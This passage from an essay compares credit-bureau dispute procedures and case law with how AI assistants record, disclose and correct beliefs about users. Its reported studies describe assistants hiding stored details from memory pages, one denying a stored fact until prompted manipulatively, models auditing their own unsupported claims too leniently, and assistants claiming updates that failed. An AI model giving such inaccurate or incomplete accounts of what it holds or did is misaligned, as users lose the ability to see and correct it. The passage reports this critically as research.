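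An assistant could run this comparison itself when the user asks about something important, such as a mortgage. If a belief had changed the recommendation, the assistant could say, "I suggested a smaller loan because I have a note that you are in financial difficulty." That would do for Dana what an adverse-action notice does for a rejected borrower. The comparison would take extra computing, and the assistant would need several answers of each kind to tell the effect of the belief from ordinary variation.

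### How much the memory page leaves out

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two personas with 83 attributes each, such as a medical condition, an income and a home address, and chose unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. In scripted chats, the personas revealed these details while asking for ordinary help, and never told the assistant to remember anything.

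The researchers then deleted the chats, which should have left only the stored memory. They looked at the memory page where there was one, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Specific questions minus page |
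|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 points |
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 points |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 points |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 0 points |

On average, the page showed users a smaller share of the 83 attributes than specific questions revealed, by about 21 percentage points. This gap understates how much of the stored information was missing, because the 83 include attributes that were not stored. ChatGPT's page showed 33 attributes, about half of the 67 that the three methods found together.

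Claude did best, but its page was also incomplete. The page and the specific questions each revealed 21 attributes, though not all the same ones. The three methods together found 26, so the page was missing five.

Asking the assistant is a poor substitute for a complete list. In both ChatGPT and Claude, the general question revealed less than the memory page. Specific questions worked better, but a user has to know what to ask and may have to ask more than once. The researchers ran each experiment three times. ChatGPT revealed 71% of the attributes at least once, but only 35% of its individual answers to specific questions contained the right value. Copilot once denied having a persona's birth date, then revealed it after a more manipulative prompt.

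The size of the gap is uncertain. Two personas are a small sample, and the paid versions may behave differently. An assistant can work out an age from a stored date of birth, so a correct answer does not always prove that it had stored that attribute. Some answers may also have come from deleted chats that had not fully disappeared, since every assistant still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything they could. If so, the assistants had less hidden memory than the figures suggest, but the user still could not see the information.

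OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, which is probably a smaller problem. Two people independently labelled 500 of them and agreed closely, and GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99% of the time.

The products have changed since the summer. Gemini had no visible memory when Jarin and colleagues tested it, and Claude's list of topics arrived in August, so the gaps for those two could have changed. The result for ChatGPT fits OpenAI's statement that the summary is incomplete.

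### Telling the user what a correction did

People also need to see the outcome of a dispute. Equifax sends consumers an automatically generated letter with a short explanation, followed by the revised information from their file. The CFPB found in its 2025 order that these letters routinely failed to tell people what had happened.

In some letters, Equifax said it had both verified the disputed information as accurate and deleted it. Other letters mentioned changes that did not appear in the revised file. The letters did not show the item before and after the dispute, so consumers had to work out what had changed. In many cases, Equifax also failed to send the new report that the law requires.

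In 2020 Equifax found that its letters had wrongly described about 50,000 people's dismissed bankruptcies as "discharged". A discharge releases a person from debts, whereas a dismissal closes the case without doing so. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax sent about 250,000 people letters saying their reinvestigation was still in progress when it had already finished, so anyone who believed the letter would have kept waiting. At the company's usual volume, this would be roughly one dispute in fifty.

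An assistant can easily make the same mistakes, because saying "I've updated that" and changing the stored memory are separate operations. The model can write the sentence even if the change failed or affected the wrong entry. So the assistant should check the stored memory after the change and base its report on that. The report should show the old wording beside the new, list any other beliefs that changed, and state whether the correction is in effect. Dana would see that "Dana is in financial difficulty" had become "Dana's brother has lost his job and cannot keep up with his loan payments", and that the line about her being anxious about money was gone.

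Gemini offers part of this. Ellis typed an instruction to remove the fact that she had two cats, and a pop-up confirmed the change. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. There may be good reasons to keep such a trace, but a user who is told that a fact has been removed should also learn what remains.

The report must also distinguish outcomes that look alike to the user. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes it refer to something less often but does not delete the original source, so calling the result a deletion would be false. OpenAI says deletions and updates can take a while to spread, while Anthropic says a change requested in a chat applies from the next conversation. So an assistant may have to report a correction as pending, and it should send another message once the correction takes effect.

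### Whether people want to see it all

A complete list of beliefs could be very long, and some inferences about a person's moods or failings would be unpleasant to read. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* that giving users more control can also mean more mental effort and "privacy fatigue", in which people grow tired of making decisions about their data.

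The 18 people interviewed still wanted to see more. One complained that the system notified users when it updated a memory but never showed which memory it had used. Another wanted to know which memory a new one had replaced. Someone else imagined a warning icon that would show a conflicting update and let the user choose whether to accept it.

Several interviewees were uneasy specifically about the system drawing inferences about them, which one compared to "running naked", but hiding the inferences would not stop the system from drawing them. Interviewees asked to be told what the system had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inferences. One thought users needed to see how memory influenced answers, because this would reduce the anxiety of dealing with a "black box". Monteiro and colleagues' participants were also generally more interested than distressed when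 they saw what a tool had inferred about them.

All 18 interviewees were Chinese, and most were young and well educated. People may also request things in an interview that they would not use. One interviewee had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and another, an AI researcher, had not used the feature. Some wanted detailed supervision, while others wanted only rough supervision.

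Zhang and colleagues suggest that new memories could remain pending until the user approves, edits or rejects them. For a list of saved memories, the user would make one decision per entry, which is probably manageable. But if the system constantly rewrites a summary, the requests would keep coming, and many people would start approving them without reading them.

Credit law avoids this problem because it doesn't make anyone read their file. People can request the full disclosure, and they get a notice only when the report has counted against them. An assistant could likewise keep a complete list under clear headings, much as one interviewee wanted memory to be like a book with a table of contents. It would interrupt the user only when a belief had changed important advice or when it was about to store something sensitive.

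People who would rather not read what the assistant has concluded about them could leave the list closed. But the company should not leave a belief off the list and still let the assistant use it. If OpenAI considers a detail unsuitable for the summary, ChatGPT should not base advice on it either.

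## What it takes to check a disputed belief

Suppose Dana finds the memory "Dana is in financial difficulty" and objects to it. To find out whether she is right, the system has to look beyond the record for evidence that could show it to be wrong. Rereading the record or a copy of it is not enough, because a copy matches the original whether or not the original is true.

Some outside evidence is useless because it is equally likely whether the disputed belief is true or false. Suppose a consumer says a thief opened a credit card account in her name, and the investigator starts out thinking that fraud is as likely as not. He compares the name and Social Security number on the account with hers. A thief would have used the right details, so say they match in 98% of both genuine and fraudulent accounts. After a match, the chance that the account is genuine is still 50%. Suppose instead that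 he compares the handwriting on the application with hers, and that it matches in 90% of genuine cases and 10% of fraudulent ones. A match now raises the chance that the account is genuine to 90%, and a mismatch lowers it to 10%. These percentages are made up, but credit bureaus and furnishers have settled disputes by comparing names and numbers.

### How a complaint becomes a two-digit code

The CFPB's order against Equifax describes in detail how a dispute usually proceeds. Suppose Dana missed a loan payment because her bank had blocked her account. Her credit report shows the payment as late without giving the reason, so she complains to Equifax and encloses a letter from the bank admitting its error.

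Equifax first turns the complaint into numeric codes. If Dana writes or phones, an agent picks the code, and the company's procedures encouraged agents to choose from a few common, generic ones. If she uses the website, she must pick from ready-made descriptions that cover less than a quarter of the codes, with little guidance on how to choose. Her story about the blocked account might become something like "disputes payment history". Equifax can add a line of text, but the CFPB found this text was sometimes "cryptic or garbled". People who complained online rarely added any, because nobody told them what would help.

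The code or codes then go onto an Automated Credit Dispute Verification form, along with any text and supporting documents. Equifax sends the form to the lender through e-OSCAR, a platform it owns jointly with three other credit reporting companies. By this point, the attached letter may be the only record of why the payment was late. Equifax's agents did not review most of the documents that consumers submitted online, which violated company policy.

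The lender replies to Equifax with a two-digit code that means the item is accurate, should be changed, or should be deleted. If something has to change, the lender also sends the new account details, but it has no way to explain what it looked at. It would send the same code whether it phoned Dana's bank or only reread its own payment ledger. The ledger shows a late payment, so the lender will probably answer "accurate".

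Equifax keeps, changes or deletes the item as the code directs. In the "vast majority" of disputes it did this without review, and it did not look for inconsistencies even when the consumer's documents cast doubt on the furnisher's reply. Automated rules caught some illogical replies but missed others. Equifax also had no process for considering, in an individual dispute, whether the furnisher might have systemic problems.

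Equifax settled a few disputes itself, for example when a consumer sent a type of document that it accepted as proof. It sent bankruptcy disputes to a company that supplies public records and, until February 2023, generally did not include the consumer's documents. The supplier ran an automated search, and Equifax relied on the result. Equifax's policies did not provide for agents to check PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, even when the consumer's documents contradicted the supplier's result. PACER is cheap and easy to use, so an agent could have read the court's own record.

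Equifax was handling disputes much the same way twenty years earlier. In October 2005 William Schweitzer told the company that an account on his file was for a vehicle that only his daughter owned. He also gave the case number and dates of his own bankruptcy. According to *William Schweitzer, Jr. v. Equifax Information Solutions*, Equifax sent the lender a verification form and then wrote to Schweitzer that it had "verified that this item belongs to you". The letter referred to information from the original source but gave him no way to tell whether the lender had looked beyond its own records.

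### When repeating the source is not enough

Several of the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have considered how far a bureau must look beyond the source of its information. An influential early ruling, the Third Circuit's *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), went against the bureau now known as TransUnion. Jennifer Cushman was a college student in 1993 when someone, possibly a member of her household, applied for three credit cards in her name and ran up about $2,400 in debt.

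When Cushman disputed the debts, a Trans Union clerk phoned two of the card companies. The clerk asked whether her name, address and Social Security number matched their records, and whether she had opened a fraud investigation. The details matched because the impostor had supplied them, and Trans Union left both debts on her report. It expected its clerks to complete ten investigations an hour. Cushman wrote again and offered to sign sworn statements, and Trans Union repeated the check.

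She got the debts removed only after going to the card companies herself in September 1995. A Citibank employee compared her handwriting with that on the application and concluded that someone had obtained the card by fraud. The other two companies reached similar conclusions.

The trial judge had ruled for Trans Union without letting the jury decide. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that a reinvestigation must involve more than "merely parroting" the source. How much more the bureau must do depends on whether it has been warned that the source may be unreliable, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do. The court didn't require a handwriting comparison in every dispute, and it left a jury to decide whether Trans Union had been negligent.

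A credit bureau's files may already contain the evidence that exposes an error. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), the Third Circuit considered a credit report on a car buyer, Cortez. The dealer had read in it that her name matched one on a government list of people with whom American businesses generally may not deal. Trans Union's records showed that Cortez was born in May 1944, while the person on the list was born in June 1971. Cortez asked the company four times to stop linking her to the list. Trans Union admitted that it had never looked beyond the name, and argued that an investigation would have been pointless because it could not change the government's list.

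The court called this argument disingenuous because Cortez had not asked for any change to the list. She complained that Trans Union had attached somebody else's entry to her. If Trans Union had asked the government whether the entry was correct, the government would have truthfully said yes, and the error would have remained. The assistant's memory about Dana has the same fault, because it attributes her brother's money trouble to her. The trouble is real, so a check has to establish whose it is.

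### The case for leaving it to the furnisher

Bureaus have a serious reason for deferring to furnishers, who hold the original records. A bureau has never dealt with the borrower and normally has neither the signed application nor the payment ledger. Even in Cushman's case, the decisive document was in Citibank's files. In an appeal brief, Trans Union (2022) argued that bureaus are not tribunals and need not decide whether a consumer legally owes a debt. It said the law is designed for consumers to take such disputes to the furnisher, and that it was entitled to rely on the furnisher's reporting. The bureaus' trade association, the CDIA, cites a ruling that "no amount of resources" could let Trans Union act as a tribunal.

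A credit bureau can reasonably leave the check to the furnisher when the disagreement is about whether a contract is binding, since a clerk at the bureau can't cancel a debt, but this is hard to defend when the answer is in a public court record or a date of birth the bureau already holds. It also assumes that the furnisher properly checks when asked.

Furnishers don't always do so. In July 2018 Experian, another national bureau, forwarded a complaint from a man named Ingram to Waypoint, which had reported the debt. The complaint included the words "THIS IS NOT MY ACCOUNT". As the Third Circuit describes the case, a Waypoint employee updated his address and confirmed the name and Social Security number, but did not investigate possible fraud. Ingram contends that this took thirteen seconds. If the bureau relies on the furnisher to investigate and the furnisher only compares the complaint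 with its own database, neither examines any new evidence.

Bureaus also have reason to be wary of what consumers send them. *Norman v. TransUnion, LLC* (2023) describes a 2019 review by one of TransUnion's fraud specialists. She randomly sampled 75 people who had won disputes with supporting documents, such as letters that appeared to come from creditors, and judged that 73 of the disputes involved a forged or fraudulent letter. She then contacted the creditors, and all 33 that replied confirmed the forgeries.

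The sample included only successful disputes with this kind of support, so it doesn't show how common forgery is among disputes in general. An expert for the consumers in the lawsuit also pointed out that none of the 75 belonged to the group suing. Still, a real check protects accurate records as well as correcting false ones. Trans Union had been removing information based on forged letters, and its specialist confirmed the fraud by contacting the supposed authors.

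### Which errors a court will recognise

In the past few years, several appeals courts have limited the errors for which a consumer can sue. In *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc.* (2026), the Tenth Circuit joined the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits in requiring an error to be "objectively and readily verifiable". This standard covers copying mistakes and errors that become clear when settled law is applied to known facts. It excludes disputes that would require complex fact-gathering, an answer to an unsettled legal question, or a decision about whom to believe.

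Courts have held that a credit-report dispute can be verifiable even when it raises legal questions. A lower court dismissed a woman's claim against a furnisher, Carter-Young, because her dispute raised such questions. The Fourth Circuit (2025) revived the claim, saying that "no hard line" makes legal disputes unverifiable.

Three months later, Equifax won *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025) in the Fifth Circuit. Mary Reyes said that an overdue credit card balance came from identity theft. According to the Texas Bankers Association's *Fifth Circuit Sides with Credit Reporting Agencies in FCRA Dispute*, the card issuer replied that the charges had gone through the chip of a card in her possession, and that nobody could duplicate the chip. A chip record is better evidence than a matching name, although it doesn't establish who was holding the card. Reyes lost because her claim of inaccuracy depended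 on the debt being invalid, which no court had yet accepted.

Robbin Ward's case shows how much the test can exclude. His daughter rented an apartment in Texas in his name, using copies of his driver's licence and Social Security card, along with altered copies of her own pay stubs. She did not pay all the rent, and the debt passed to a collector, National Credit Systems. Ward reported identity theft and sent documents showing that he lived and worked in Colorado. After several months, the collector decided that the identifying documents were correct and continued to report the debt. A jury awarded Ward $500,000 for emotional distress.

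The Tenth Circuit overturned the award in July 2026. The documents could not show whether Ward had known what his daughter was doing or had protected her afterwards. Even if the collector had contacted her and she had confessed, the collector would still have had to decide whether to believe her, and the court held that furnishers are neither qualified nor obliged to do that. The court did not rule out claims by other victims of identity theft, such as a Florida man whose supposed car loan carried a Social Security number that wasn't his.

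Ward's lawyer, Matthew Osborne, told the television station Denver7 (*Your credit report may be harder to fix*) that the court had made up the test without really defining it, and that companies could now avoid investigating by saying they couldn't verify a complaint. The opinion does explain the test in some detail, and it says furnishers must still investigate disputes that a bureau sends them. But a consumer who cannot prove the right kind of error cannot win damages under this part of the law, however poor the investigation was, so Osborne is right that furnishers now risk less by doing very little. The ruling concerns furnishers, but Troutman (2026), a defence-side law firm, says courts apply the rule to bureaus too.

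An assistant that adopted this test could easily correct some beliefs but hardly correct others at all. If it has recorded that a user is vegetarian, it can check the transcript to see whether the user ever said so. If the user only asked for a vegetarian lasagne recipe, the assistant has recorded a request as a trait, and the transcript will show the mistake. It is harder to tell from the chats whether the user eats meat. A later request for a roast chicken recipe might mean that the belief is wrong, or that guests are coming. The user could say which, but the courts' test gives little help to someone whose only evidence is their own word.

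The belief that a user "is anxious" could refer to a mood, a temperament or a medical condition, and no single document would refute all three. The system can verify only that the user wrote on a certain day that she was nervous about an exam. An assistant that accepted only disputes it could easily verify would correct its misreadings of particular messages but keep its judgments about users' characters, which are often the beliefs users most want to challenge.

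### What happens after an unsuccessful dispute

In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 people from its earlier accuracy study who still had at least one unresolved dispute. By then 37 of them (31%) accepted that the original information was correct. The other 84 believed that at least some of it was still wrong. Thirty-eight of them planned to continue their dispute, 42 planned to give up, and four were undecided.

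These are the participants' own opinions, and some of the 84 may well have been mistaken, as the 37 evidently thought they had been. But 42 people, more than a third of the group, intended to stop complaining about information they still considered false. A bureau that took silence for agreement would count them as satisfied. An assistant could make the same mistake if it treated a belief as confirmed because the user had stopped objecting.

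### Assistants that check their own work

A credit bureau can ask the lender about a disputed debt, but when a user disputes an assistant's memory, there is usually no outside source to ask. Some beliefs come from one, such as a flight confirmation in a connected email account, but many come from conversations that the assistant's provider stores. The provider often has the original evidence, which puts it in a better position than a credit bureau. The risk is that the assistant will instead check a more convenient record, such as a memory summary it wrote earlier.

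In an August 2026 study, Sun and colleagues tested how 12 models described fictional people, and also had each model audit its own answers. They showed each model its answer again, along with the three facts it had received about the person, and asked it to label each claim as stated, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype, or invented. They then compared these labels with those of a separate judge. On a sample of 400 claims, the judge and a human reviewer agreed 95% of the time about whether a claim was unsupported.

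Five of the models show how far the two assessments could differ:

| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the separate judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all 12 models, those whose own audits listed the fewest unsupported claims tended to have the most. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. With so few models, the plausible range ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real reversal. The researchers suggest that some models label their own inferences more strictly than others. Either way, a low figure from a model's own audit is not evidence that the model is more careful than others.

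The audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. The researchers divided each model's answers into a better and a worse half according to the judge. For a random pair with one answer from each half, the chance that the model's own audit found a higher rate of unsupported claims in the worse answer ranged from 58% to 83% across models. Guessing would give 50%, and nine of the 12 models reached at least 74%. An assistant could therefore use a self-audit to decide which memories to examine first, but the audit would be wrong too often to settle a dispute.

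Every model in this test could see the original facts, so the test compares checkers but doesn't show what happens when a model checks a belief against an old summary. A smaller trial comes closer to that situation. In each of eight rounds of conversation, each model received its current memory of an invented person and one new message, then updated the memory. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. In the second round it recorded that one person had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept this even after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

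Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. The trial can't show how often a real assistant would keep a mistaken inference, because it involved only two invented people and the models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But commercial systems also carry old memories forward, and an early guess can easily affect how a model interprets everything that follows.

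The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer from the three facts and had them explain each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. This suggests that models can often tell evidence from guesswork when they are given the evidence and asked about it directly.

### Two ways to check Dana's memory

Dana's assistant could check the memory "Dana is in financial difficulty" by seeing whether its other records agree. Her memory summary describes her as anxious about money, and the assistant's mortgage advice in the spring was cautious. Both fit the disputed memory, so the assistant tells Dana it has checked the memory and found it correct.

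This check is circular because the line about anxiety and the cautious advice both came from the disputed memory. The assistant has three records that agree, but all of them go back to one misreading of one message. Ten more records with the same origin would not make the memory any more likely to be true.

The assistant could instead use the record of where the memory came from to find the original chat. In that chat, Dana asked for the hardship letter and described her brother's finances but not her own. The assistant should correct the memory and the summary line based on it, and tell Dana that its mortgage advice relied on a mistake.

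Rereading the chat does not guarantee the right answer, because the model that wrote the memory misread the same message. Seeing the disputed memory first may also bias how a model reads the message. It would be safer to show a second model only the message, ask who is short of money, and compare its answer with the memory. The assistant should also show the message to Dana, who would immediately point to the word "brother".

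The chat shows only that the assistant had no basis for believing Dana's finances were unsound, not that they are sound. If she had deleted the chat, the assistant might have nothing to check except its own later records. It should then tell her that it could not check the memory, rather than describe it as verified.

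## Who has to prove what

If Dana has deleted the chat about the hardship letter, neither she nor her assistant can show what she wrote. The assistant must still keep or drop the memory that she is in financial difficulty. Its choice depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side can show what is true.

"Burden of proof" can mean the duty to produce evidence, such as a bank letter or the text of a chat, or the duty to persuade whoever is deciding. A dispute process also needs a default outcome for when the evidence settles nothing. In court, the side that has to persuade loses a tie. A company that handles disputes about its own records can combine these rules differently. It could ask a user for a document and still resolve every remaining doubt in her favour, or it could ask her for nothing and keep every belief it can't disprove.

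### The default in credit law

Under credit law, a bureau must delete or modify information it cannot verify, so the default favours the consumer. This rule dates from the 1970 Act, and Congress kept it when it rewrote the procedure in 1996 (see the notes in the U.S. Code). Under the 1970 text, contradictory information in a consumer's file was not by itself a reasonable ground for calling her dispute frivolous. Congress dropped that provision in 1996 and let bureaus end an investigation if the consumer supplied too little information to investigate.

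The consumer therefore has to give the bureau enough information to investigate, but she doesn't have to prove her case. Suppose a woman's credit report lists a $600 debt to a gym that has since closed. She says she cancelled her membership and owed nothing. Neither she nor the debt collector has any paperwork. The bureau has to delete the debt from her report, even though it may be genuine.

This will sometimes deprive lenders of accurate information. But the collector chose to report the debt and the bureau chose to sell the report, so they are better placed to keep records than the woman is. She might also have to prove a negative, such as never having opened an account.

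### How the burden moved to the consumer

Deleting unverified items by default helps a consumer only if the bureau admits that it could not verify the item. Equifax usually counted an item as verified once the company that reported it replied that it was accurate. The consumer then needed documents strong enough to overcome that reply, and the CFPB found in its 2025 order that Equifax accepted only a narrowly defined set.

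Equifax generally required a document to show the consumer's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. It rejected many otherwise reliable documents because they lacked one of these details or gave only part of the account number. It would probably have rejected Dana's letter from the bank that wrongly blocked her account, because that bank had no reason to quote the number of a loan she held elsewhere. Equifax also rejected some documents that met its criteria.

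Consumers could not adapt to these criteria because Equifax did not publish them or tell people when or why it had found a document insufficient. The order requires the company's online dispute system to show examples of documents it accepts as proof for each type of dispute.

Equifax presumed that a consumer's third or later dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous or irrelevant unless it contained new information. A bureau needs some way to deal with people who send the same letter every week, but a consumer may also repeat a dispute because nobody checked it properly the first time, or because a corrected error has come back. The CFPB found that Equifax could not reliably recognise such cases, and that it knew this but had not devoted the resources to fixing it.

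These policies could trap a careful consumer. Suppose she sends a genuine letter that shows only the last four digits of her account number, and Equifax disregards it without explanation. She sends it again, and the same thing happens. On her third attempt, Equifax asks for new information, but she doesn't know that the missing digits were the problem. Under the order, Equifax must review her disputes from the previous 90 days before it calls a new one frivolous. If it accepts the repeat dispute, it must look for possible reasons she repeated it before deciding against her.

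### What a consumer has to prove in court

Consumers can sue a bureau for failing to reinvestigate properly, but they then carry the burden of proof. Courts generally require them to show first that the disputed item was inaccurate. Mary Reyes's case against Equifax failed on this point.

The requirement makes sense when a court is awarding damages. If a woman really owes a debt, a careless investigation that leaves it on her report has not deprived her of a loan she should have got. But the requirement also makes the default very hard for consumers to enforce. If the bureau keeps the unverifiable gym debt on file, the woman can win damages only by proving she owed nothing, and she relied on the default because she couldn't prove that. A regulator can still act against the bureau, as the CFPB did with Equifax.

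### Blocking first and checking later

Victims of identity theft get a much faster remedy. Under the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), a bureau must stop reporting an item within four business days of receiving the required documents. The consumer has to prove who she is, identify the item, state that it does not relate to any transaction of hers, and enclose an identity theft report. The report can be a police report or a sworn statement filed with the FTC, and filing a false one is a crime.

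The bureau blocks the item without waiting to hear from the furnisher, and notifies the furnisher that the information may result from identity theft. The bureau may refuse or lift the block if it reasonably determines that the consumer requested it in error, misrepresented an important fact, or obtained goods, services or money from the transaction. The consumer still has to produce evidence, but after that the bureau needs a reason to refuse.

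It makes sense to accept a sworn report in place of other documents, since a victim can hardly produce the paperwork for an account someone else opened. But Equifax undermined the rule. According to the CFPB, between 2017 and 2019 it did not review affidavits and police reports submitted online with identity-theft disputes, so it did not block the items. It later started reviewing them but rejected some under restrictive criteria that it again did not disclose to consumers.

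### Mass disputes and credit repair

The bureaus reply that a lenient procedure invites abuse. If a bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify in time, someone with a poor but accurate credit history can dispute every item and hope that some furnishers don't answer. Some credit-repair firms try to remove accurate information for paying customers. The forged creditor letters that TransUnion's fraud specialist uncovered show that the bureaus have grounds for concern.

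Recent figures on volume come from the CFPB's complaint portal, which forwards complaints to companies. They exclude disputes that people send straight to a bureau. However, *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* (National Mortgage News) reports that the CFPB required bureaus to treat portal complaints as disputes. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports 3.2 million complaints of all kinds in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025.

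In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB said complaints about credit reporting had grown from more than 150,000 in 2019 to over five million in 2025. It attributed the growth to several overlapping causes, including credit-repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that act for individuals, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

The statement also contains evidence that many complaints were justified. The three national bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with "non-monetary relief" in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, and they reported updating and deleting more inaccurate accounts. An increase of 800,000 would be unlikely if nearly all the additional complaints were baseless. But relief grew by about 60% while complaints roughly doubled, so a smaller share probably succeeded. Companies also defined such relief inconsistently, and a bureau may delete a genuine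 debt because nobody verified it. The figures are compatible with an increase in both honest and abusive complaints.

There is less evidence about complaints written with AI. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints and that these complaints use measurably different language. That difference doesn't make the complaints less likely to be true. A credit-repair firm could use ChatGPT to write a thousand plausible letters, but somebody who writes poorly may need it to explain a real error. A bureau that treated the style of AI writing as a sign of abuse would penalise them both.

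The CFPB has responded partly by making complaints harder to file. *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, objects to notices that appeared on the complaint portal on 4 February. The notices warn people not to complain about credit reporting until they have filed a dispute with the bureau and waited 45 days. Chi Chi Wu, who works on credit reporting at the Center, told National Mortgage News that the agency seemed to be deterring complaints "in a rather heavy-handed manner". She also opposed an industry proposal to limit complaints from a single internet address, because people without broadband at home may file from a library.

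The CFPB has since added two-factor authentication, which requires people creating an account to verify an email address and a mobile number. This is a better response to impersonation than demanding more documents, because it checks who is complaining without making a genuine error harder to prove. It won't stop people who dispute accurate debts under their own names.

### What proof European law allows

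General data-protection laws cover much more than credit files. In the European Union, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment*, 2025).

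Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the organisation verifies it. The organisation may keep storing the data, but it needs the person's consent for any other use, with limited exceptions such as legal claims. If Dana's assistant followed this rule, it would stop using the memory about financial difficulty while it looked for the original chat. In an ordinary credit dispute, by contrast, the item can keep appearing on reports throughout the investigation. Neither GDPR article sets a default for data that the organisation cannot verify.

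The Court of Justice of the European Union has limited the proof that an organisation may demand. Its press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), describes the case of VP, an Iranian who relied on a transgender identity and obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014. VP's medical certificates stated that VP was born female but had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female. In 2022 VP used the same certificates to request a correction, and the authority refused because VP had not provided proof of gender reassignment surgery.

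In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required", but may never ask for proof of surgery. Demanding such proof undermines the rights to personal integrity and private life, and it isn't needed to keep the register reliable, because a medical certificate may be enough. An organisation can therefore ask a person for evidence, but it can't make the correction depend on evidence that would be unreasonable to demand.

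The Court also said that accuracy depends on why the organisation collected the data. If Hungary recorded gender to identify refugees, the entry would appear to refer to VP's lived gender. The accuracy of an assistant's beliefs can also depend on their purpose. The belief that a user's name is Dana is accurate for greeting her, even if her passport says Daniela, but would be wrong on a visa application.

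People can still disagree about what a record is for. EU Law Analysis (2026) reports that Hungarian courts, including the supreme court, rejected a later claim that relied on *Deldits*. The claimant argued that the register recorded "sex" rather than "sex at birth", so it should reflect her lived identity.

### When California accepts a person's word

California's regulations set a more precise standard of proof. The version that took effect on 1 January 2026, issued by the state's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026), requires a business to consider the "totality of the circumstances" when someone asks it to correct personal information. These include the nature of the information, how the business obtained it, and any documents about its accuracy. The business may refuse if it finds that the information is more likely than not accurate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it can't refuse on this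 ground.

The business has to consider any documents the person sends, but it can require documents only if they are needed to rebut its own. It may ask for more documentation when the information is essential to the business's functioning, and less when the information harms the person. If the business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the person's assertion may be enough.

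It is unclear how this would apply to an assistant's inferences. Dana sent the message about the hardship letter, but the assistant concluded that she was in financial difficulty, so the company that runs it could itself count as the source. The provision about a person's assertion would then not strictly apply. But the company must still weigh all the circumstances, and with the chat deleted, it would have little evidence to contradict Dana.

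The CPPA also allows a business to refuse a request if it denied the same one within the past six months, about twice the period Equifax used. But the business must explain any denial, including what was inadequate about the documents, and it must treat the request as new if the person sends further documentation. A business can also refuse a request if it has a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive, but it must explain why it believes this.

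### How sure an assistant needs to be

An assistant could vary how much proof it asks for according to how much harm a mistake would do. When a user corrects one of the assistant's beliefs, let p be the chance that the correction is right, k the harm of keeping a false belief, and a the harm of accepting a false correction.

If the assistant keeps its belief, it causes harm k whenever the correction was right, so the expected harm is p × k. If it accepts the correction, it causes harm a whenever the correction was wrong, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × a. Accepting is better when

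(1 − p) × a < p × k.

Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + k). The assistant should therefore accept the correction without more proof when

**p > a / (a + k).**

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which matches California's "more likely than not" test. Doubling both harms doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

Suppose an assistant believes a user likes mushrooms, and she tells it she hates them. If it wrongly keeps the belief, it will go on suggesting meals she won't eat. If it wrongly accepts the correction, she will miss a few recipes. If the first error is five times as bad as the second (k = 5 and a = 1), the threshold for accepting the correction is a probability of 1/6, or about 0.17, that it is right.

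Suppose a user says he is an adult after the assistant has estimated that he is a minor. Wrongly treating him as a child would be a nuisance, but wrongly treating him as an adult could do serious harm. With illustrative values of k = 5 and a = 50, the threshold is 50/55, or about 0.91.

The table shows what would happen if 100 users made each correction and 80 of them were right.

| Correction | Threshold | Harm if the assistant accepts all 100 | Harm if it rejects all 100 |
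|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food preference | 0.17 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 80 × 5 = 400 |
| Claim to be an adult | 0.91 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 80 × 5 = 400 |

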